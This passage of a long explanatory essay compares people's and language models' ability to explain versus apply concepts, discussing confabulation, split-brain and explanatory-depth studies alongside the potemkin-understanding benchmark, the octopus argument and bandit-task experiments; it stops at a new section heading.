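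Students may apply the wrong theory to one problem but not to a similar one. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) asked people about a ball shot out of a curved tube and about water coming out of a curled hose. Some people who thought the ball would keep curving said the water would come out straight. They didn't apply what they knew about hoses to the tube.

### False reasons for real choices

The factory and dropped-ball examples call for subject explanations, but people are also often wrong about why they themselves did something. The best-known evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which was the best quality. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left and 40% chose the one on the far right, with the shares for the other two falling in between. Nobody gave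 position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words before naming a brand of detergent. If the pairs included "ocean" and "moon", they were more likely to say Tide. Across several such questions, the memorised words doubled the rate of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked why, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

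Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible cause from common knowledge, without special access to the real one. They pointed out that outsiders who guess at someone's reasons tend to name the same ones. Psychologists use the word confabulation for a sincere but false self-explanation made up after the fact.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. A shopper may have examined the pairs from left to right, found each no worse than the one before, and settled on the last. Position would then have affected her choice only through the order in which she looked, and she could truthfully deny preferring things on the right. The detergent study has a different limit. If the rate of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason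 for some of them.

A later experiment avoids these problems. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, so those features couldn't have been why they chose the other one.

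None of this shows that people are always wrong about themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of a report depends on how a person produces it. Someone who thinks aloud while doing long division reports what she is attending to at that moment. Someone who explains later why she liked a pair of stockings has to reconstruct a cause she may never have noticed, so her report deserves less trust.

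### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly processes what is seen on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

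He almost certainly chose the shovel because of the snow, which the left, talking half of his brain hadn't seen. Gazzaniga thinks everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. If he is right, people can sound confident about their reasons whether or not they know them.

The evidence for confabulation comes from only a handful of patients, all of whom had epilepsy before their operations, and much of it consists of individual exchanges like the one about the shovel. P.S. may also have been making a sensible guess because someone had asked him a question.

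Researchers now disagree about how divided these patients are. Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two split-brain patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view and where it was. On the usual account, the talking hemisphere should have missed everything on one side. But neither patient could compare two pictures on opposite sides, so something was still divided. Gazzaniga has disputed the team's interpretation, suggesting that the hemispheres may pass each other cues or use other pathways. The results make it less safe to assume that P.S. couldn't have known about the snow, though they don't show that he did. The experiment with the faces, on people with intact brains, is better evidence that people make up reasons.

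P.S. was probably wrong about why his left hand chose the shovel, but he was right about how to clean a chicken shed. Similarly, a skater can correctly explain why thin ice breaks even if she is wrong about why she stayed near the edge.

### How a zip works

Most people think they can explain more than they can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), first with 16 Yale graduate students and later with undergraduates. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. On average, the second ratings were lower.

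Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it when people rated their knowledge of film plots or of procedures such as baking biscuits, so it isn't just general overconfidence. People can see the parts of a zip and work it easily, and they may mistake this for knowing what the parts do. With a film, even people who have never tried to recount the plot have probably noticed whether they remember the ending.

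The fall in ratings has replicated well. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found it for political policies and reported that people also became more moderate after trying to explain the policies they supported. In 2021 Crawford and Ruscio repeated this study three times. People again lowered their estimates of how well they understood the policies, but they didn't become more moderate.

Doing up a zip takes only the knowledge that it closes when you pull the tab. Knowing how the slider forces the teeth together would show in other actions, such as repairing a zip that keeps coming apart, and people who can't explain the mechanism probably can't do that either. So the illusion isn't another case of use without explanation, and it isn't evidence against either test. It does mean that people's own opinion of how well they understand something can't replace a test.

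### Kinds, degrees and obstacles

The obvious interpretation of these splits is that there is more than one kind of understanding, perhaps a practical kind shown in action and a theoretical kind shown in speech. Each test would then measure its own kind, and neither ability would be necessary for understanding in general. Some findings about memory fit this. Dienes and Fahey report that whether a player chose well at a given output level was unrelated to whether she recognised that level from before. They also cite Squire and Frambach's finding (1990) that patients with amnesia were at first no worse than other people at tasks like the sugar factory.

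This is good evidence for more than one kind of memory, but to establish two kinds of understanding, researchers would have to find people who can act on something they can't explain, and others who can explain the same thing but can't act on it. The factory players don't qualify because those who practised had learned what to do in certain situations, while those who were instructed had learned a rule.

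Another possibility is that there is one kind of understanding and these people have only some of it. Zelazo explains the three-year-olds this way. On this view, passing either test shows some understanding, and passing both usually shows more. But people don't always learn to act and to explain in the same order, so any version of this view that requires a fixed order is wrong. Factory players improved before they could give useful instructions, while physics students learn to state laws long before they can apply them.

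A better measure of how much a person understands is how many different questions and situations she can handle, whether by speaking or by acting. The three-year-old can handle "trucks" but not "blue trucks", in words or with cards. The physics student can handle the hose but not the tube. Tests of use and tests of explanation then sample the same range, and either can mislead if the tester asks only easy questions. This measure seems to fit most of the evidence, and it agrees with Hills's list, which includes both explaining and drawing conclusions about new cases.

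Sometimes, though, a person understands something but can't show it, most clearly when she lacks the words. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men whose brain damage had destroyed most of their grammar. They couldn't reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", but they could still do arithmetic, including sums in which the order matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They could hardly have explained in words why the two answers differ. Unless we say that they no longer understood subtraction, we have to accept that a person can understand it without being able to explain it in words.

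Poor control of action can hide understanding in the same way, as it may have done when children heard "sun" and had to point to the moon. Both tests are therefore only indicators of understanding. But anyone could explain away any failure by blaming some obstacle. That excuse is convincing only if a tester can identify the obstacle, remove it without teaching the person anything, and then see her succeed. Naming the card removes the obstacle in this way for some three-year-olds, as does talking aloud for the instructed players in Berry and Broadbent's study. The excuse would be hard to defend for the physics students, who mostly need more teaching.

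These researchers all looked for splits, so their results don't show how common splits are. In ordinary schoolwork, explaining and performing tend to go together. In *Allow Me to Explain*, Modrek and Lombrozo (2024) gave 127 pupils aged 10 to 12 some data and scored how well they used it to justify their conclusions about what makes a good astronaut. Pupils who explained better got higher marks in the following year's state mathematics and English tests, even after accounting for their earlier marks. The association was small, and it may partly reflect something else, such as diligence. Still, it gives teachers some reason to treat a good explanation as a sign that a pupil will do well on other tasks. This evidence comes from people, so language models, which can show similar splits, need separate testing.

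## Language models that define a concept and misapply it

If a pupil can say that a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, her teacher will usually assume that she could recognise one too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds for language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Models from 2024 and early 2025 could define nearly every concept in the study but often made mistakes when they had to use them.

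### Keystones and potemkins

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition, and her own haikus will all be wrong in the same way. So a short exam can show whether a person understands a concept, even though an examiner could ask endless questions about it.

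Let X be the set of strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where f(x) = 1 means x counts as valid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have.

A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. In other words, a person who gets the whole keystone right must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone but differs from f\* somewhere else. The strings it gets wrong are called potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

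Suppose that the only mistake people ever make about haikus is the one about eight syllables:

| String | Correct (f\*) | Mistaken person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 1 |

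People make only one mistake, and anyone who gets the first string right isn't making it, so that string is a keystone by itself. The model also gets the first string right, but it wrongly accepts the last poem, which makes that poem a potemkin.

AI developers often test models on school and medical exams, which were designed for people. Mancoridis and colleagues show that these exams are valid tests of a model's understanding if models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people (Fₗ = Fₕ). It would be enough if models had no misunderstandings that people lack. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a good exam result is much weaker evidence of understanding. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of the remaining questions right, but this doesn't show that it could write a haiku.

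This argument is correct, but to apply it, someone has to find out which misunderstandings people actually have.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task:

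* **Classifying.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts in which people ask whether they are overreacting.
* **Generating.** The model writes its own example under certain constraints. For instance, the example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
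* **Editing.** The model changes something so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one. It might have to complete a haiku that has a piece missing.

The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks, but these numbers are on different scales. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the other two rates, so 0.40 means 40% wrong. Without any doubling, the percentages of wrong answers were:

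| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. The doubling does make the results harder to read, but the post then halves all three columns, so its figures for generating and editing are too low.

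Error rates also varied widely between subjects. In game theory, the seven models misclassified about 21% of the examples on average, but about 71% of the games they wrote were wrong, including every game by Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL. For psychological biases, the models misclassified about 35% of the Reddit posts, but only about 16% of their own examples failed. A model that lacked a concept should do badly at both classifying and writing examples, so these failures probably have several causes.

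In game theory, the constraints must have caused some of the trouble. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random between actions, and neither could do better by changing their own probabilities. A model might have to invent a game in which the first player takes her first action with probability 0.3. For this to be an equilibrium, the second player must do equally well with either of his actions, so the model has to find payoffs that balance. Suppose his first action earns him 9 when she takes her first action and 1 when she takes her second, while his second action earns him 2 and 4 in the same two cases. On average, his first action earns 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 and his second earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. Many economics students who can define the equilibrium would probably get this wrong without pencil and paper. The same difficulty affects the overall result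 for editing, since 630 of the 791 edits were in game theory.

The Reddit posts have a different problem because their correct answers depend on judgment. Three psychologists decided whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority's answer counted as correct. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. A model that disagrees with two of the three psychologists may still understand the concept.

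The literary failures are harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote words that didn't rhyme where the scheme required them to. When the researchers asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme.

### Models that reject their own examples

GPT-4o's answer about its own rhyme raises the question of whether models have a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, like the person who counts eight syllables, or no consistent idea. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own responses and asked whether each was an example of the concept. They defined incoherence as the rate at which a model's judgments contradicted what it had been asked to write, again doubled so that 1 stands for chance.

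The average score was 0.22, which means that models' answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5, whose answers in game theory were no more consistent than chance. The other seven models were all below 10%, and OpenAI's o3-mini was at only about 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept. This describes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reasonably well, but it seems too strong for most of the others.

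The second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If it answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades the answers, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

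Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. If the model is right to reject its own answer, it must have misunderstood the question when it answered. If it is wrong to reject the answer, it misunderstood when it graded. The procedure misses cases where the model makes the same mistake both times.

However, this counts every slip as a misunderstanding of the concept. In one of the paper's examples, Claude correctly says that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then writes a question in which the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of another person's mother were brothers. Claude correctly answers that the two people are third cousins, but rejects this answer when grading it. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also miscount the generations here.

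The two automatic measures don't agree with each other either. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had the worst scores for incoherence, but on the second procedure Claude 3.5 had the best score of the nine models and GPT-4o the third best. Gemini 2.0 rarely gave inconsistent answers about its own examples, yet it had the worst score on the second procedure. If both measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

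### The Generative AI Paradox

Two years earlier, researchers had found a similar gap between writing something and judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that if a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person will understand it better. In symbols, with g for performance at generating, u for performance on tests of understanding, and t for the task:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

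Here ε is some reasonably large margin. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then among the strongest models, in two ways. In the selective test, the model had to pick the right answer from several instead of writing one. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about a text it had written.

On 10 of the 13 sets of language tasks, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven. How well they picked depended a lot on the wrong options. In one summarising task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well with both kinds. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about the story, it answered that they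 had sketched only one design.

Nouha Dziri, a co-author, told Science News that people have to understand something before they can write it correctly. That isn't always true, since people can pass exams by memorising model answers. The results for images are also weaker than those for text, because the experiments tested generation and understanding in different systems. Midjourney produced the images, and other systems, such as CLIP, had to match them to descriptions.

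The paradox shows that a model can use a piece of information in one way and not in another, as the reversal curse experiments found with GPT-3. It doesn't show a model explaining something it can't use, because neither writing an answer nor picking one requires an explanation. Mancoridis and colleagues at least compare defining a concept with using it.

### Would people have done better?

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, people did the same selection tasks as the models. They also answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models that had written them. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people could answer such questions about their own writing.

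Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They respond to the worry that the tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but the researchers chose them for this purpose, so they don't show how common such mistakes were among the failures.

The missing comparison matters because the definition of a keystone depends on it. If even some people can define a concept correctly and still misunderstand it, then the definition isn't a keystone, and a model that does the same hasn't shown potemkin understanding. The LessWrong post objects that students do this all the time. McCarthy made the same complaint about the definition of continuity, and Mazur's physics students could recite Newton's third law but gave the wrong answer about the forces between a colliding truck and car.

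Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They simulated longer keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. A model that passed one was only a little more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But this is a high standard, since even someone who gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

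The formal framework is also too strict about errors. It describes a person by a single function f, and any string that she gets wrong makes f different from f\*. By this standard, a poet who once miscounts a line doesn't understand haikus. A better test is whether the errors persist when she checks her work. Some of the errors that models make with haikus and rhymes may come from reading text as tokens. A token needn't correspond to a syllable, so a model that knows exactly what a haiku is may still struggle to count its syllables.

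So the study supports the claim that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that models fail in ways that people never do. A pupil who can define a slant rhyme has probably seen a few and thought about them, whereas a model has read the definition many times and could produce it even if it had learned little else about slant rhymes. Even the paper's critic on LessWrong guesses that people's error rates would probably be below 20 or 30%. That seems right for rhymes but may not be for mixed-strategy equilibria.

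A definition also explains little. Hills's pupil has to explain new cases, such as ice sinking in alcohol, while a definition only gives the meaning of a word such as "haiku". The seven models passed a test that someone could pass from memory, so they are more like a soldier who can quote Clausewitz than one who can explain him. To find models that really can explain a concept but not apply it, researchers would also have to ask for reasons, such as why a particular poem isn't a haiku, and then check whether the models still misclassify similar poems.

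### Explaining how to compare decimals

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 claimed 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked to explain how to compare decimals, it gave the right method, which is to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. It used the same two numbers as its worked example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but got the comparison wrong.

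Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and says it reverses the usual order in nature, where animals are competent at many things they don't comprehend. The proposed mechanism has three parts.

The first is about how a network represents numbers. The network turns each token into a list of values called an embedding, and training has to find one embedding for each token that works in every context. "9.11" appears in sums, in software version numbers, and in articles about the attacks of 11 September. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, the words "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal".

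The second part concerns calculation. Suppose a model has to complete "43 × 78 =". Its attention layers can gather the numbers and the multiplication sign, but they only mix information already in the text, so the feed-forward layers have to supply the answer, 3354. Zhang points out that the feed-forward layers compute functions made of flat pieces. Multiplication is curved, so these layers can approximate it within a limited range but never match it exactly. According to Zhang, training therefore leads them to memorise which patterns go with which results.

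Finally, a model learns to predict both descriptions of long multiplication and worked examples of it as text. It can get better at both without learning to use one to guide the other.

This last part is plausible, and it resembles Berglund and colleagues' explanation of the reversal curse. The evidence for memorised patterns is weaker. Zhang followed LLaMA2-7B through ten multiplications and ten additions and found that its internal state moved gradually closer to its final state from layer to layer. A network that used a proper algorithm might well do the same. The network's multiplication can also be approximate, as long as it makes the right digits the most likely ones.

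Few people who can explain long multiplication can multiply 43 by 78 at a glance. They write down the steps, and so can a language model. Zhang accepts that intermediate steps let these networks solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but regards them as a workaround rather than a cure. That seems harsh, since column arithmetic works around the same limitation in people. Zhang also excludes tools and models trained to reason at length from the analysis, and leaves it to future work to show that those models have the same problem.

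Claude's correct worked example suggests that it could use the method once it was writing out the steps. A person who answered hastily and then got it right on paper would have understood decimals but failed to use that understanding in her first answer. That is a fault, but a smaller one than Zhang's title implies.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. Several newer studies test something similar.

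*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and three other models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions altered by deleting a phrase or swapping a few words. The models caught most of the altered definitions but also rejected many of the correct ones. The researchers had expected them to accept the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Opus 4.6 was more lenient than the other models and often accepted a definition after pointing out a problem with it.

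Some of those rejections may be sensible. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that determines the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too. The study also didn't have the models use the terms, so it can't show whether they would misapply them.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared describing a strategy with carrying it out in simulated markets. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in up to a third of cases, depending on the instructions, but carried one out in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it carried out a correct strategy as often as it described one, about 26% of the time. The paper says this closes the gap, but judging by its figures, the model still described the right strategy without following it in about 15% of cases. Both models are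 small and cheap, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

The gap also depends a great deal on the questions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or thinks with how well they apply it. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper can't know the milk is sour but still predict that she will put it back. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second set, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognising mental states. No single one of these tests is enough to estimate how large the gap is in general.

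The closest follow-up to the potemkin study is *PotARCin* (2026), which replaces familiar concepts with new ones. Five models saw a few examples of how one grid turns into another, and had to work out the rule and write it as a program. They then had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, and produce pairs of their own. This avoids two weaknesses of the original study. The models could not have memorised definitions of the new rules, and the researchers could check each model's other answers by running its program instead of relying on a vote.

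The models often contradicted correct programs they had written. This is better evidence of a split between explaining a concept and applying it than anything in the original study, because writing a working program takes much more than reciting a definition. But a programmer who has written a flawless sorting program may still make mistakes when sorting two hundred names by hand. She would normally run the program instead, and a model with access to a computer could do the same.

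## Whether language models act on what they know

In the potemkin experiments, writing a haiku counted as using the concept of a haiku. A sceptic could object that a language model never uses anything, because it only predicts which words are likely to come next. If that's right, a model can't act on a fact at all, so it fails the test of use regardless of how it performs on any task.

### The octopus and the bear

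The best-known argument of this kind is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They hold that people use words to convey something, which they call a communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in a language (E) with the intents (I) it can convey. Understanding an expression is working out the intent behind it. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words with a window and with what the speaker wants done to it. A system trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

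They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. The reply pleases A only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has. The octopus can't help her because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

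Bender and Koller put the same emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would probably give A usable advice, such as backing away slowly instead of running. This alone doesn't refute Bender and Koller. Their scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic", as the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, so a good answer about a bear doesn't prove that a system understands. But they also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and each kind of question such systems learn to answer well makes this prediction less plausible.

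Current chatbots are an imperfect test of the prediction, though, because their training also includes people's ratings of their answers, and often images. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, or from examples that people have labelled. So their argument doesn't apply directly to the chatbots most people use, and the success of those chatbots doesn't directly refute it.

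### Whether words can be actions

The sceptic also confuses how a system was trained with what it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. An example is the argument that developers trained a model to predict text, so it only predicts text and can't reason. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but nobody concludes that a squirrel burying nuts is only reproducing. Millière and Buckner think we usually have to study the trained model to find out what it can do.

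Text probably also connects a model to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, borrow a barometer example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A fall in air pressure both moves the needle and brings on the storm, so the needle carries information about the storm although neither causes the other. Similarly, people write about bears partly because of what bears do, so a model trained on that writing could pick up information about bears. A clever enough reader could even form hypotheses about what produced the text, much as scientists do about things too small to see.

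Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm opinion about the octopus. The octopus carries some information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about it, but it may have nothing inside it that works like a model of a catapult. It seems best to ask what else the octopus could do. If it could work out from the messages that a tighter rope would throw the coconut further, it would understand something about catapults, even if it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit.

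Producing words can be a way of acting on a fact. An ambulance dispatcher who tells a caller how to stop the bleeding has acted on what she knows, although all she did was talk. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who spends her whole life exchanging text, and they see no reason why she couldn't have beliefs and desires. Words count as action in this sense if they depend on the facts and serve some aim, and the same test applies to a skater's movements. A printer's text fails this test because what it prints doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

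AI agents can act as well as produce text. In 2023 Google researchers connected a language model to a robot arm that could fetch a bag of crisps from a counter when someone asked for it.

### Representations and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether a model has beliefs and desires into two. The first is whether it has internal states that represent the world. The second is whether it has stable dispositions to act, of the kind beliefs and desires would explain.

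Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories. The state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in reasonably sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a process that selected it, such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five and so have internal representations.

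Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. A probe could read from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The model was therefore using this information, unlike the models whose stored facts only a probe could find. Other researchers have argued that the model relies on thousands of narrow rules, so its grasp of the game may be messier than these results suggest.

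Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something, for him, means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, an observer can attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if its behavior shows a fairly stable pattern. Software agents seem to show one, since they make plans, test their work and try something else when a plan fails.

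Goldstein and Levinstein object that a language model agent gets its goals from the user and usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems a strong reason to deny that the agent acts on what it knows. A plumber who mends a boiler because a customer asked her to is still acting on what she knows about boilers, even if she forgets the visit by evening.

They think instability is potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behavior. Suppose a model advises someone to pay off her debts before investing, but gives the opposite advice when she rephrases the question. It is then hard to say which advice the model believes, or whether it believes either.

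Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This lets us still attribute beliefs, but makes them much less useful, because we could predict little about what a model will do today from what it did yesterday. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. That may be true in some cases, but almost any inconsistency would fit this explanation, so it needs independent support, such as a prediction about which wording will produce which answer. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models are when the prompt changes.

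### Choosing a button

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else within a single answer. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a task called a multi-armed bandit, in which a player has several buttons and 50 presses. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. To earn as much as possible, she has to decide when to keep pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far and when to try one that might be better.

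A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a score and chooses the highest:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second part is a bonus for buttons she knows little about. Suppose she has pressed red four times and green once, and hasn't tried blue:

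| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Green | 1 | 0.3 | 1.79 | 2.09 |
| Blue | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

Red has the best average, but the method chooses blue, since the bonus for an untried button is infinite.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and choose accordingly. Over 64 games, its calculations gave the highest score to the right button on 87% of turns, which they counted as correct reasoning. But it chose that button only 21% of the time. It made what they call a greedy choice 58% of the time, pressing the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried (green in the example above).

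The paper also gives 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices, and it isn't clear whether the 58% and 21% are shares of all turns or only of those with correct reasoning. Either way, the model made the greedy choice nearly three times as often as the right one.

A greedy choice, meaning the best button tried so far, can only be a mistake while some button remains untried, because once the model has tried them all, that button is the best one overall. So the model mostly went wrong by leaving buttons untried even though it had calculated higher scores for them. In the paper's sample response, for example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and added, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest score, at 1.47, and pressed green.

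In that response, the model acted on its conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its calculations. If the response is typical, "knowing but not doing" is a slightly misleading description, since the model failed to draw an obvious inference from what it had written. It still failed to use information it had, like the models that could define a haiku but not write one, except that here the information was a few lines earlier in its own answer.

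When Schmied and colleagues made the model try each button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. It could choose sensibly between buttons once it had seen their rewards, but it was poor at trying new buttons on its own.

They also trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 further with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed buttons, and the training strengthened whatever had led to higher rewards. Both versions then earned more. With ten buttons, the smallest version tried about 40% of them before training and about 50% after. When the researchers added a bonus reward for pressing a new button, it tried about 70%. Training also helped the smallest version at noughts and crosses. Its average score against an opponent who moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

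Schmied and colleagues say that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they didn't measure that directly. They counted how often correct reasoning led to wrong choices only in the 27B model, and they report the effects of training only for the smaller models. The trained models may have become better at following their reasoning, become better at reasoning, or just picked up a habit of pressing new buttons. The rewards may also have given them more of an aim to act on, since Ryle's skater keeps to the edge only if he cares whether the ice will hold.

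### Tasks that take hours or days

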